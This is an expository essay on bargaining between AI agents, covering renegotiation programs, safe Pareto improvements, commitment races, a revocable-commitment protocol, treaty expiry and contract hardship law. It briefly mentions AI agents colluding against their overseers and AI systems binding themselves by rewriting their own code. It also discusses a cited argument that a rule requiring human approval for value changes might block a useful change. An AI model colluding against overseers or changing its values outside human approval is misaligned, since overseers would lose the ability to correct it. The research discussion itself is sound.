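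In DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the default. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the shared outcomes, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for both sides. Otherwise, the defaults stand. The principals need to use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because either can get the effect of a different rule by changing its set.

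Suppose Principal 1 will accept Slot 1 and anything no better than Slot 1 for either side. If Principal 2's set includes Slot 1, Principal 1 may get its payoff of 3. If Principal 2 instead announces that it will accept Slot 2 and anything no better than Slot 2 for either side, the best outcome in both sets is Slot 3. Principal 1 therefore keeps its chance of its best result without risking a missed meeting.

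The sets must also depend on the other side's program. Suppose the programs would otherwise have settled on a lottery with equal chances of Slot 1 and no meeting, worth 1.5 to Principal 1 and 0.5 to Principal 2. If Principal 1 adds Slot 3 to its set, the rule might pick Slot 3 instead, and Principal 1 would lose 0.5. Principal 1 should therefore offer Slot 3 only to programs against which it would otherwise do no better than Slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the whole procedure conditional set-valued renegotiation.

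Their main theorem gives the minimum payoffs that this procedure guarantees. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain from a change without somebody else losing. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. The worst of these is Slot 2 for Principal 1 and Slot 1 for Principal 2, and each principal gets 1 in its worst case. These two payoffs form the floor. Under the theorem's assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that secures both of them at least the floor, so here neither does worse than if it had given in completely.

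To reach the floor, each program adds certain outcomes to its set after a missed meeting. Principal 1's program adds every outcome that gives Principal 2 exactly 1 and Principal 1 at least 1. Principal 2's program does the same with the roles swapped. The only outcome both programs add is the one that gives each principal 1.

These additions are safe because Principal 1 never offers Principal 2 more than it would get at Slot 1, so Principal 2 has no reason to become less willing to accept Slot 1. If Principal 1 also offered a coin flip between Slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each, Principal 2 would have a good reason to drop Slot 1 from its set and hold out for the coin flip. The theorem also assumes that adding outcomes both sides prefer to the current result never leads the selection rule to pick an outcome that either side likes less than the current one.

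DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation guarantees nothing beyond the floor, even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and improve the outcome in each one. Each player may believe that the other will probably give in almost completely in the last round. Each player's best plan is then to concede a tiny amount per round and wait. If both do this, they may finish with 1.01 each, when a coin flip would have given them 2.

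### What the floor is worth in a sale

The guarantee is valuable when failing to agree is worse than giving in. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of mutually assured destruction, where both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. Under the theorem's assumptions, they will avoid annihilation.

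When the programs haggle over a price, however, the floor can be no better than having no deal. Suppose both agents in the data-processing job had listed the event and the variant in advance, and either can cancel for free. If the supplier's program accepts no less than 90 for the variant and the buyer's offers no more than 70, they fail to trade and each side gets zero, leaving aside the supplier's sunk 25. If the programs can settle on any price from 60 to 100, each side's floor is its worst efficient outcome, which is paying 100 for the buyer and receiving 60 for the supplier. Both floors are also zero.

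The agents could raise the floor by agreeing in advance to keep the price between 70 and 90. Each agent's worst efficient outcome would then give it 10. The programs could reach this floor of 10 each, on average, by flipping a coin between trading at 80 and not trading at all. This is better than certain failure, but it loses the gain of 40 half the time, and the supplier still does not recover its 25.

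### Readable code, known payoffs and trusting beliefs

This all assumes that each program can recognise the other as a renegotiation program, find its default and work out how the two defaults would play against each other. That is realistic for short scripts but much harder for opaque language models. Duclaux and colleagues note that outsiders can often only query a deployed model, or know little more than its model family. In their model of partial transparency, each program receives probabilities for what the other might be instead of seeing its code. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in simulated populations where successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger because they worry about AI agents colluding against their overseers, but it also suggests that some cooperation can survive without full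 access to code.

A developer could put the renegotiation steps in a short, readable script around an opaque model. The other side could check the script, but would still need to know what the model would have demanded if nobody had offered to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 plans, lists verifying this as an open problem. If a partner cannot verify how an agent would have acted in other circumstances, it may fear that the agent is asking for more because a clash would now do less harm.

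The theorem also assumes that both players know all the actions and what every outcome is worth to each of them. DiGiovanni and Clifton relax part of this assumption. In an example they adapt from earlier work on war, one country does not know whether the other's army is weak or strong. A strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. It may therefore refuse, and the two go to war although both would have preferred a settlement. A program can prevent this by revealing the information only to a program that is committed to the settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

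Private information of this sort still concerns a known list of possibilities. The first country knows that the army is either weak or strong and that the weak point is in one of two places, and it assigns a probability to each possibility. In the data-processing job, the buyer's program could disclose in the same way whether the output is worth 100 or 80 to the buyer, but not the value of a variant the buyer has never thought of.

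The assumption about beliefs is the hardest to judge. DiGiovanni defends it by imagining an agent that offers a fallback only to partners that do not bargain harder against agents willing to renegotiate. A partner that did bargain harder would lose the fallback, so it has no reason to. But DiGiovanni concedes that the published set-valued program instead offers the fallback to any program of the right type. In the scheduling game, Principal 2 might have accepted Slot 1 for fear of missing the meeting. Once it is sure of getting 1 anyway, it can refuse Slot 1 and hold out for Slot 2. Making the offer conditional should fix this, though DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed it formally.

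Another objection is that an agent might look only at whether its partner renegotiates at all, and demand more from every partner that does. It might avoid studying the partner's code in more detail for fear that others will exploit how it responds to what it learns.

To guard against this, an agent may insist on what DiGiovanni calls participation independence: its partner must make the same demands whether or not the agent agrees to renegotiate. A stricter condition requires the partner to make the same demands it would have made if it had known the agent would refuse. A partner that always demands 60% of a resource meets the first condition, but it could fail the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that a clash would be costly. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. The theorem also has both sides commit independently, which rules out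 a race to commit first.

### Improving the game instead of the program

Renegotiation programs are one way to achieve a safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original proposal, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, changes the instructions that principals give their representatives. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. A country can send its army or only its leader, and can demand the desert or hold back. Having an army is always better than not having one, so both commissions will raise armies, and if both demand the desert, there is a war.

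The countries can instead instruct their commissions to send only leaders, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice with different labels. If they would have clashed in the original game, they will presumably clash in this one too, but without fighting a war. Each country gives the instruction only on condition that the other does, since otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

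Neither country needs to estimate how likely war was. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that representatives never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that programs can implement any such improvement as a program equilibrium if each player could expect at least its guaranteed minimum under the original instructions. The idea extends to an outsider, such as a platform, that decides which game the agents play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies when one game is a safe choice over another however the agents resolve them.

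For AI agents, the difficulty is showing that a representative really has the altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. The simplest is a promise not to take certain actions. Another is a token game, in which the players agree beforehand what they will really do for each combination of otherwise meaningless moves, then write their moves on pieces of paper and turn them over together.

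Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries that dispute a newly ice-free seaway. In the original game, a country that wins the disputed part gets 5 and the loser gets 0, while joint control gives each 2. The token game changes a payoff of v into

0.6v + 2

The winner still gets 5, but the loser now gets 2, and joint control is worth 3.2 to each. The countries achieve the payoffs of 5 and 2 through a lottery over more ambitious claims that neither would have made by default. The formula keeps the payoffs in the same order and proportion, so the countries should write down the same moves they would have made at sea. Each outcome is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces.

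A theorem by Sauerberg and Oesterheld implies that token games cannot fix the scheduling game. Slots 1 and 2 are already efficient, and each principal gets 3 from one and 1 from the other, so no safe improvement can change those payoffs. A straight-line formula that leaves both 3 and 1 unchanged leaves every other number unchanged too, so a missed meeting would still be worth 0. A third kind of promise does work if the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. They can then promise to do something better whenever that default is inefficient. This is close to what renegotiation programs do, and it again requires each side to see the other's default.

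Money can help in some of the cases where token games fail. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the players pay each other or sell a financial contract to an outsider. In the scheduling game, if the payoffs are sums of money, the principals could always meet at Slot 1 and use payments to reproduce what they would have earned from their token moves. The contract pays its buyer 4, the full value of the meeting, when those moves would have led to a missed meeting, and 2 when they would have led to Slot 3. An outsider who thinks a missed meeting is 25% likely and otherwise expects an efficient slot would value the contract at 1. The principals can sell it for up to that amount and share the money, whatever the token moves turn out to be.

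The outsider must not be able to influence the players, and the players must not learn the price until they have moved, because it would reveal what the outsider expects. Only the outsider needs to estimate probabilities. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between players made safe improvements much more common and larger, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. These results matter for supply contracts, in which the parties can usually pay each other by adjusting the price.

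### Events that nobody put in the program

These programs resolve clashing demands but do not yet handle unforeseen events, because every action and payoff has to be in the model from the start. The irrelevance theorem assumes that the parties can forecast payoffs, but does not require them to describe the events behind those payoffs. A renegotiation program also needs a list of the possible actions.

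If both agents in the data-processing job had submitted renegotiation programs when they signed, the programs would not have detected the problem. After the event, the defaults still deliver the old output for 90. Each program's payoff table still lists that output's value as 100 and doesn't include the variant, so both programs classify the outcome as efficient and leave it unchanged.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda is more general in one respect, because DiGiovanni defines safe Pareto improvements for agents that do not yet know which programs they will use. The definition therefore covers an agent that has not decided how it will bargain. But it still starts from a fixed set of actions and payoffs, so it does not cover an agent that has not discovered what it could bargain over.

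We can only infer how a renegotiation routine could accept new options. It would need a way for either side to report that the table is out of date, and a standard format for proposing a new option, specifying details such as the output, price and delivery date. The old contract could stay in force until both programs accept the proposal. A false report would then gain the buyer little, because the supplier could refuse any change and still collect its 90.

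The programs would also need a way to value the new option. Oesterheld and Conitzer's design helps because its programs can include an instruction to hand a decision to an intelligent representative. The supplier's program could ask a language model, or the supplier itself, whether the variant at 140 is better than the old terms. The set-valued procedure could then search for proposals that both sides accept. This would be ordinary renegotiation carried out by software, with the old contract remaining in force if no such proposal were found.

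The floor would not carry over so easily, because it depends on the full list of efficient outcomes. Suppose someone discovers a Slot 4 in the scheduling game that is worth 4 to Principal 1 and 0.5 to Principal 2. It becomes the worst efficient outcome for Principal 2, whose floor falls from 1 to 0.5. Principal 1 would have a reason to search for such options, and Principal 2 would have a reason not to let the program recognise them.

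The principals could agree that new options may raise the old floor but never lower it. This would work for Slot 4, because Slot 3 is still available and still gives each of them 1. It would not work if the event had destroyed the outcomes the old floor depended on. In the data-processing job, the same event makes the old output worthless and the variant valuable.

Participation independence would be harder to check as well. The buyer would want to know that the supplier is not charging more for the variant because both programs renegotiate, but there is no record of what the supplier would otherwise have charged, since the variant is new. The agents could use sealed moves, as in the token game, with each committing to a price for the variant before learning whether the other was willing to renegotiate. This would show that the price did not respond to the other side's decision, though the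 supplier might still have raised it because it expected the buyer to take part.

The main practical concern in the agenda is that agents or their developers will accidentally rule out safe improvements. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. This seemingly prudent rule could prevent a useful change if a war had left no humans to approve it. The developer could have written a narrow exception for that case. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering such alternatives.

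A renegotiation program could cause the same problem at its first step, when it checks whether it recognises the other program's type. If the supplier later installs a routine that can handle new options, the buyer's old program may not recognise it and may fall back on the default. The agents could avoid this by agreeing at the outset on how to approve new versions, for example by requiring both principals to sign each one. But the principals would then have to be available when the event occurs, and either could withhold its signature to get a better price.

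## Trial periods, expiry dates and the race to commit first

The guarantees for renegotiation programs assume that neither side can influence the other by committing first. In practice an agent can choose when to commit, and committing first often brings a better deal. Agents therefore have a reason to commit early, when they have thought least about what might happen.

### Why agents hurry

The game of chicken shows the advantage of going first. Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can either drive straight on ("dare") or swerve into the bushes.

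| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | −100, −100 | 10, −20 |
| Alice swerves | −20, 10 | −20, −20 |

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it, he can choose only between −20 and −100, so he swerves and she gets 10. Bob could win in the same way. The danger is that news takes time to arrive. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability q that Bob has already thrown out his wheel. Throwing out hers then earns her, on average,

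10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q

Throwing out the wheel beats the −20 from swerving whenever q is below about 27%. If both drivers estimate q at 20%, both throw out their wheels and crash.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) extends the point to all agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect them to work and give in to credible threats, so an agent that commits early can largely control those that commit later. An agent is early if it commits before it knows of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time, so learning about the other side can itself put an agent at a disadvantage. Each agent gains by committing sooner, even though the group would do better if they all thought first.

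Rules meant to be fair can clash too. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit early to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. Suppose they must divide 100 units of computing capacity, and the smaller user can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, gives the larger user 67 and the smaller user 33. If the larger user has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and the smaller user to the Nash split, they demand 117 units in total.

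One objection is that capable agents would foresee the dangers of racing to commit first and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early makes them choose before they are capable enough to choose well. People rarely get into such conflicts, but an AI can bind itself by changing its own code, and it may have less reason than a person to fear retaliation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, and accepts that concern for reputation outweighs it in most ordinary dealings.

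A firm may give all its agents the same bargaining rules long before any of them meets a counterparty, even for dealings that look as ordinary as a supply contract. Suppose the supplier's agent must never accept less than half of the joint gain from changing a contract, and the buyer's agent must never pay more than the original price for a substitute. Both rules sound sensible, but after the event in the data-processing job, the supplier's agent must charge at least 140 for the variant and the buyer's agent can pay at most 90, so they cannot switch. The buyer loses 90 and the supplier makes 5, whereas switching would have left them 100 better off in total.

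### Committing to a procedure before the terms

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) divides such an encounter into two phases, separated by the time T when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs bargain. Each reports what it demands and what it will do if talks fail, and they either reach compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and carry out their fallback plans. Before T, an agent can restrict which programs it will use, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking more and developing better ways to commit.

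The programs can be conditional. One might demand everything if it can prove that its opponent will give in, and half otherwise. But clashes are still possible. In an example from DiGiovanni's research agenda, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before choosing his own. But DiGiovanni points out in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that this gives Alice a reason to add a clause that demands more from anyone who looked first, because anyone who looks is probably willing to adapt. Bob then has to choose between a safer bargain on worse terms and a riskier one on better terms. The same problem arises if he commits without looking to a program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with hers. Renegotiation programs can avoid it by refusing to renegotiate with a partner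 that demands more of them because they are willing to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni also doubts that agents could prevent clashes by predicting each other. Alice may have seen how Bob bargained before, but perhaps only when less was at stake, and he may have changed his view of other agents since.

An agent might also deliberately avoid information. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that she is committed to it. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, hoping that she will see it and give in. If Bob can see that Alice has blocked herself from learning what he commits to, he has less reason to make the demand, because it cannot influence her. The risk is that Bob blocks himself from learning about her commitments for the same reason.

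Partial commitments, which rule out some programs without selecting one, are a less drastic way to gain time. DiGiovanni's examples include handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory and writing a norm of impartial bargaining into a document that others can audit. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games have a similar structure, since the players commit in advance to a rule that turns the game's result into real actions.

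The agents in the data-processing job could agree on a procedure when they sign and settle the new terms later. For instance, they could agree that the old contract stands until they replace it, and that the buyer may make one final offer for any substitute. The buyer would then offer the substitute's cost plus the 30 the supplier can earn from the old output, which again gives 90 for the variant. If the only useful substitute had cost 95 and been worth 150, a fixed limit of 90 would have blocked the trade, but this procedure would have set a price of 125. The buyer would have gained 25 instead of losing 90, and the supplier would have been no worse off.

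The agents could still race to commit first to the procedure each prefers. The right to make the final offer is valuable, since the variant's price would be 190 if the supplier had that right instead. A symmetrical procedure, such as tossing a coin for the right, would give them less reason to race.

Waiting to settle the terms can also be a mistake. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on both sides being uncertain about the future. Two firms might agree beforehand to share the losses from any surprise, but once they know a surprise has hurt one of them, the other has no reason to sign.

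### A protocol for taking commitments back

A proposed protocol called Boomerang would make every commitment provisional at first. Agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, that reliably records when each one appeared. It has four rules:

1. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period and then freezes. Nobody can shorten the period, because agents would then race to do so.
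2. Before the freeze, the agent decides whether to keep or revert its commitment and submits the decision as a hash, a code that fixes a message without revealing it. Random characters added to the message stop others from guessing it. After the freeze the agent reveals the decision, and the system rejects the commitment if the decision does not match the hash. Anyone who learns the decision before the freeze can revert the commitment, so an agent that tells its opponent will probably lose it.
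3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own commitment freezes later.
4. An agent may let someone whose commitment freezes earlier depend on its own later commitment, but the other may refuse the offer.

Suppose Alice and Bob have three minutes before they would crash, and the tentative period is one minute.

| Time | With rules 1 to 3 | With rule 4 as well |
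|---|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice commits to dare | Same |
| 0:02 | Bob commits to dare before news of Alice's commitment reaches him | Same |
| 0:37 | | Bob makes a new tentative commitment: if Alice reverts, he will stop, declare her the tougher driver and pay her 1 |
| 0:53 | Bob submits a hidden decision to revert if Alice does not | Same |
| 0:55 | Alice submits a hidden decision to keep her commitment | Alice submits a hidden decision to revert if Bob keeps his new commitment |
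| 1:04–1:07 | Both reveal their decisions, so Alice dares and Bob swerves | Both reveal their decisions, but the outcome depends on Bob's new commitment |
| 1:31–1:39 | | Bob submits and then reveals a decision to keep it, so both stop |
| Payoffs | Alice 10, Bob −20 | Alice 11, Bob −1 |

Bob's conditional decision at 0:53 is safer than daring regardless. If Alice keeps her commitment, he gets −20 instead of −100, and if she reverts, he gets 10 either way. Daring regardless would not make her revert, because she cannot see his decision until it is too late to change her own. So she can expect him to give way if she keeps her commitment.

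Without the fourth rule, Alice could not safely accept the better deal, because Bob might still dare after she had reverted. She keeps the right to refuse his offer because her inability to respond to him makes her commitment firm. But she could then keep rejecting offers to get a higher payment until time ran out, so the protocol would also need a deadline for the last offer. Agents might also rush to submit their hashes, since an early hash suggests that its sender has decided not to revert. The designer would therefore bar hashes at the start of the tentative period.

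Critics object that Alice would be better off with a real commitment than with one Bob can talk her out of. The reply is that Bob cannot force her to revert, and that his decision can depend on hers while hers cannot depend on his unless she agrees. The power to revoke mainly helps Bob, who would not have committed if the news of her commitment had arrived in time. The critics answer that slow news and side payments both depart from the standard game of chicken, and that each probably has a simpler solution. The designer accepts the first point but notes that the first three rules handle slow news without payments. The delay also helps agents that committed before they could work out the consequences.

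Proxies are a more serious problem for the protocol. Alice could announce her decision publicly and pay a proxy to add the random characters, compute the hash and submit it for her. If the proxy keeps the characters secret, nobody can use the second rule to revert her commitment. People who trust the proxy to follow her instructions will believe her announcement before the freeze. The designer leaves this problem open.

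An agent that expects to commit first has good reason to bypass the shared system and use an ordinary smart contract that takes effect at once. The designer proposes making the shared system the place where everyone commits and having its members penalise commitments made elsewhere. Penalties work best against commitments that are easy to identify, such as smart contracts, and less well against an agent that commits by staking its reputation. Imposing them also burdens the member that does it, so each member would prefer to leave it to others. Agents should be more willing to join the shared system before they know which of them will be strong enough to win the race to commit first without it.

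In the data-processing job, a trial period might expose the clash between the two firms' pricing rules, but only if someone tests the rules on a case in which the old output is useless. It would not help with an event that happens after the freeze. The supplier also should not spend its 25 before the freeze, so a longer trial period delays the work.

### Why treaties expire

When a commitment expires, the old obligations lapse and the parties bargain again using what they have learned since it took effect, so nobody has to describe possible events in advance. Scheduled renegotiation is different if the old terms stay in force when the talks fail. The price of the variant would be 80 if the old contract had lapsed, but 140 if it still bound the buyer.

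*(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016), notes that international law treats treaties as lasting indefinitely by default, and presumes that states may not withdraw from a treaty that says nothing about ending it. States usually set an end date anyway. The book reports that more than 80% of economic agreements in a random sample had one, compared with just over half of environmental agreements.

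Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that an end date can make a promise more credible, because states are more likely to keep terms they know will not bind them forever. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers expected to grow, so a permanent division of the quotas would have been almost impossible to negotiate. All of them could accept a temporary one. They changed the division in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first and last of these agreements.

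Julian Nyarko had found that American treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, which presidents conclude without the Senate's usual treaty vote. Nyarko treated this as evidence that treaties are stronger commitments. Koremenos replied that many agreements end because the parties planned it. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan concluded four successive agreements on farm exports, each with different commodities and amounts, and the cooperation outlasted every one of them. An agreement can also last because it requires little, as Koremenos thinks some vague human-rights treaties do.

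The data fit this account reasonably well. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states were more likely to set an end date when they faced more uncertainty or disliked risk more, and less likely when renegotiation would be costly. In a 2009 working paper by Koremenos, coders judged that uncertainty about future conditions affected 80% of economic agreements and 48% of environmental ones, close to the shares of each that had end dates. Separate teams coded the uncertainty and the treaty terms so that neither set of judgments would influence the other. But Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, reanalysed the 2005 data and found that states that already had agreements with each other were also more likely to set time limits, and that these earlier agreements changed the effect of uncertainty.

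End dates seem to speed up negotiations as well. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without them took twice as long to negotiate. This fits Fearon's argument that parties bargain harder over terms that will last. But states may also choose shorter agreements for subjects that are easier to settle.

A term can be too short for the parties to learn anything from it. In the model from Koremenos's earlier paper, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, states learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains, and random variation in the results makes renegotiation less useful. One poor result from the data-processing job might mean that the output has lost its value, or only that one file was bad.

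Learning can also destroy an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) models two agents who don't know which of them an agreement favours and who can each quit at any time. An agent quits once it is sufficiently convinced that it is losing. As a result, some agreements that would increase the agents' combined welfare never start, and those that do start eventually end. Under some conditions, both that combined welfare and how long the agreement lasts depend on the agents not learning too quickly. A fixed term without early exit would keep both agents in the agreement until it expired, but an agent that learned it was losing would go on losing until then.

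### A short contract or a long one with an exit fee

Suppose the buyer in the data-processing job expects to need four jobs, and the supplier has to buy all the capacity at the start, at 25 per job, 100 in total. If all goes well, a four-job contract at 90 each earns the buyer 40 and the supplier 20.

The agents could instead sign for one job at a time. By the first renewal the supplier has already paid for its capacity, and either side can walk away, so they would settle on 80 for each later job. If the first job paid only 90, the supplier would lose 10 overall. The first job therefore has to pay 120, which brings the total for four jobs back to 360.

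In a four-job contract with an exit fee, the lower limit of 10 applies to each remaining job, so a fee of 15 per remaining job is enough to deter false emergencies. For cases where something changes after the first job, the next table gives the buyer's total gain, then the supplier's. The two sides split the gain from any renegotiation equally, and the supplier matches any rival's price.

| After the first job | One job at a time | Four jobs with exit fee | Four jobs without exit |
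|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 40, 20 | 40, 20 | 40, 20 |
| Only the variant is useful | 40, 20 | 25, 35 | −110, 170 |
| No output is useful | −20, −40 | −35, −25 | −170, 110 |
| A rival offers a price of 70 | 70, −10 | 55, 5 | 40, 20 |

When only the variant is useful, the short contract gives each side what it expected, without the agents having to choose a fee. But an expiry date offers no protection until it arrives, so this result depends on when the event happens. If the event comes before the first job, the short contract still binds the buyer to pay 120 for useless output. Renegotiation would then set the price of the first variant at 170, and the buyer would lose 10 over the four jobs. With the exit fee, which would be 60 at that point, the buyer would still gain 20.

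Under the short contract, the supplier must also predict how later bargaining will go. If the buyer could dictate the renewal price, it would pay only 60 per job, and the supplier would lose 40 overall. The buyer also takes a risk, because it pays 20 more than the first job is worth and recovers this only if the supplier is still there for the later jobs. This is a poor risk to take when the supplier is an agent that can disappear and return under a new name.

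Renewing a contract takes time and effort, which is one reason people sign long ones. AI agents may be able to negotiate renewals with almost no effort, and Koremenos's findings suggest that this should favour shorter terms. The supplier would still need protection for any investment that lasts beyond the first term.

*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving costly. Similarly, a buyer that expects new suppliers to enter the market would gain 70 with short contracts but only 55 with the exit fee. A supplier that shares this expectation should ask for more than 120 for the first job.

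## Who fills the gap when the agreement is silent

Exit fees, renegotiation programs and expiry dates leave the decision to the parties, or to code they chose in advance. When the parties cannot agree and their contract does not cover what has happened, a third party may have to decide. This could be a court that applies general legal rules, or whoever can change the code that holds the money. Shared norms can also settle the matter if both sides know what their trade expects. A third party decides after the event, so it need not have foreseen it. But the parties still have to predict how it would decide, because they bargain from the outcome they expect if they fail to agree.

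In the data-processing job, a court could reach any of several results after the event. The table assumes that the agents split the gain from any further bargain equally.

| What the court does | Buyer pays in total | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain after its 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds the old contract | 140 | −40 | 55 |
| Ends the contract | 80 | 20 | −5 |
| Ends the contract and makes the buyer cover the supplier's 25 | 105 | −5 | 20 |
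| Replaces the old output with the variant at 90 | 90 | 10 | 5 |

Making the buyer cover the 25 is less fair than it sounds, because it gives the supplier four times the profit it expected. The supplier gets its investment back and still has the capacity to make the variant.

Few people would go to court over a price of 90, but the prospect of a ruling can still affect the bargain. Suppose both sides put the chance that the court would order the variant at 90 at r, and expect it to uphold the old contract otherwise. Leaving legal costs aside, they should settle at

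90r + 140 × (1 − r) = 140 − 50r

The price is 100 if r is 80% and 135 if r is 10%, so a legal rule that courts rarely apply does little for the buyer.

### When the law excuses a party

The UNIDROIT Principles are rules for international commercial contracts that parties can choose to apply. By default, a contract under these rules binds even when it turns out badly. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6*, which contains the hardship articles and an official commentary, gives the example of a carrier that agrees to ship goods at a fixed rate for two years. A political crisis pushes up the price of fuel, and the carrier asks for 5% more. It has no right to the increase because it bore the risk that its work would become more expensive.

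Hardship is the exception. It requires an event that fundamentally alters the balance of the contract, either by raising one party's costs or by lowering the value of what it receives. The event must also meet four conditions:

1. It happens, or the disadvantaged party learns of it, after the parties have made the contract.
2. That party could not reasonably have taken it into account at the time.
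3. It is beyond that party's control.
4. That party had not accepted the risk, either expressly or by entering into that kind of contract.

One illustration in the commentary resembles the running example. In 1989 an East German dealer ordered electronic goods from another socialist country for delivery at the end of 1990. By then Germany had reunified and there was no longer a market for them. The dealer can normally claim hardship, even though its only obligation was to pay a price that had not changed. The buyer in the data-processing job has a similar case, provided that the supplier knew or should have known what the output was for, and that the loss of value is objectively measurable and not just a change of mind.

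The second condition depends on what a party could reasonably have considered, which may differ from what it actually thought of. An oil supplier that fixes its price for five years despite acute tension in the region cannot claim hardship when a war makes oil much more expensive. But if a currency was slowly losing value when the parties signed, and a crisis then cuts its value by 80%, the disadvantaged party can normally claim hardship. Both events were easy to imagine. The law can therefore excuse a party when an event it had thought very unlikely happens, and refuse to excuse it when the event is one it had never thought of but a reasonable party would have.

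This standard could be demanding for AI agents. If an agent can list thousands of risks in a minute, a court may expect it to have done so, and the most capable agents would then get the least relief. An agent's records might also show that it had considered the event and dismissed it, which would give its principal a reason to limit the search or keep no records. A court could weaken this incentive by asking what a comparable agent would have found.

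A party that suffers hardship can ask to renegotiate, but must normally keep performing in the meantime. If the talks fail, either side can go to court. The court may end the contract, adapt it to restore the balance, send the parties back to negotiate or leave the terms as they are. In another of UNIDROIT's illustrations, a country bans alcohol two years into a three-year contract to import beer. If the importer can resell the beer at a lower price in a neighbouring country, the court may reduce the contract price. If it cannot, the court may end the contract but make the importer pay for the last consignment, which is already on its way. The court does not order a different product in any of the illustrations, so replacing the old output with the variant would go further than they do.

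Hardship rules can also fill gaps in a contract's own adjustment clause. Suppose a builder's price follows an index of material and labour costs. If a falling currency makes machinery more expensive, the builder has to rely on the index. If new safety rules raise its costs, it can ask to renegotiate, because the clause was not written with such rules in mind. An exit fee is harder to classify because it applies whatever the cause. A court might decide that a buyer who could leave by paying 15 had accepted the risk of any surprise.

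The relief covers only obligations a party has yet to perform, so a buyer that had paid the 90 before the event would not qualify. The rule mostly concerns long-term contracts, and agents that sign, pay and deliver within minutes would rarely have time to use it.

### A stricter test for treaties

States face a stricter test under Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A state can end, leave or suspend a treaty because of a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. The rule does not apply if the treaty establishes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change.

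If the data-processing contract were a treaty, the buyer could argue that the output's usefulness was an essential basis of its consent. The other condition would be harder to meet, because the buyer still owes 90 and only what it gets in return has changed. Article 62 also provides no power to adapt the terms, so if the buyer won, the contract would end and the supplier would lose 5.

Hungary relied on this doctrine in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of locks and power plants on the Danube. Hungary suspended its work in 1989 after intense criticism at home, and in May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia, which had almost finished its own main works, dammed the river on its territory that October and diverted 80% to 90%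 of the water. Hungary argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally, citing political upheaval, the project's declining profitability, and new environmental knowledge and law.

The court disagreed. It held that political conditions had not been an essential basis for a treaty about energy, flood control and shipping, and that profitability had not fallen far enough to transform the obligations. It also doubted that the environmental developments were completely unforeseen, and three articles of the treaty already allowed the parties to take such developments into account. These articles required the two states to protect water quality and nature, but left them to agree on the particular measures. So a revision clause can make it harder to get relief from a court, even if the clause only obliges the parties to negotiate.

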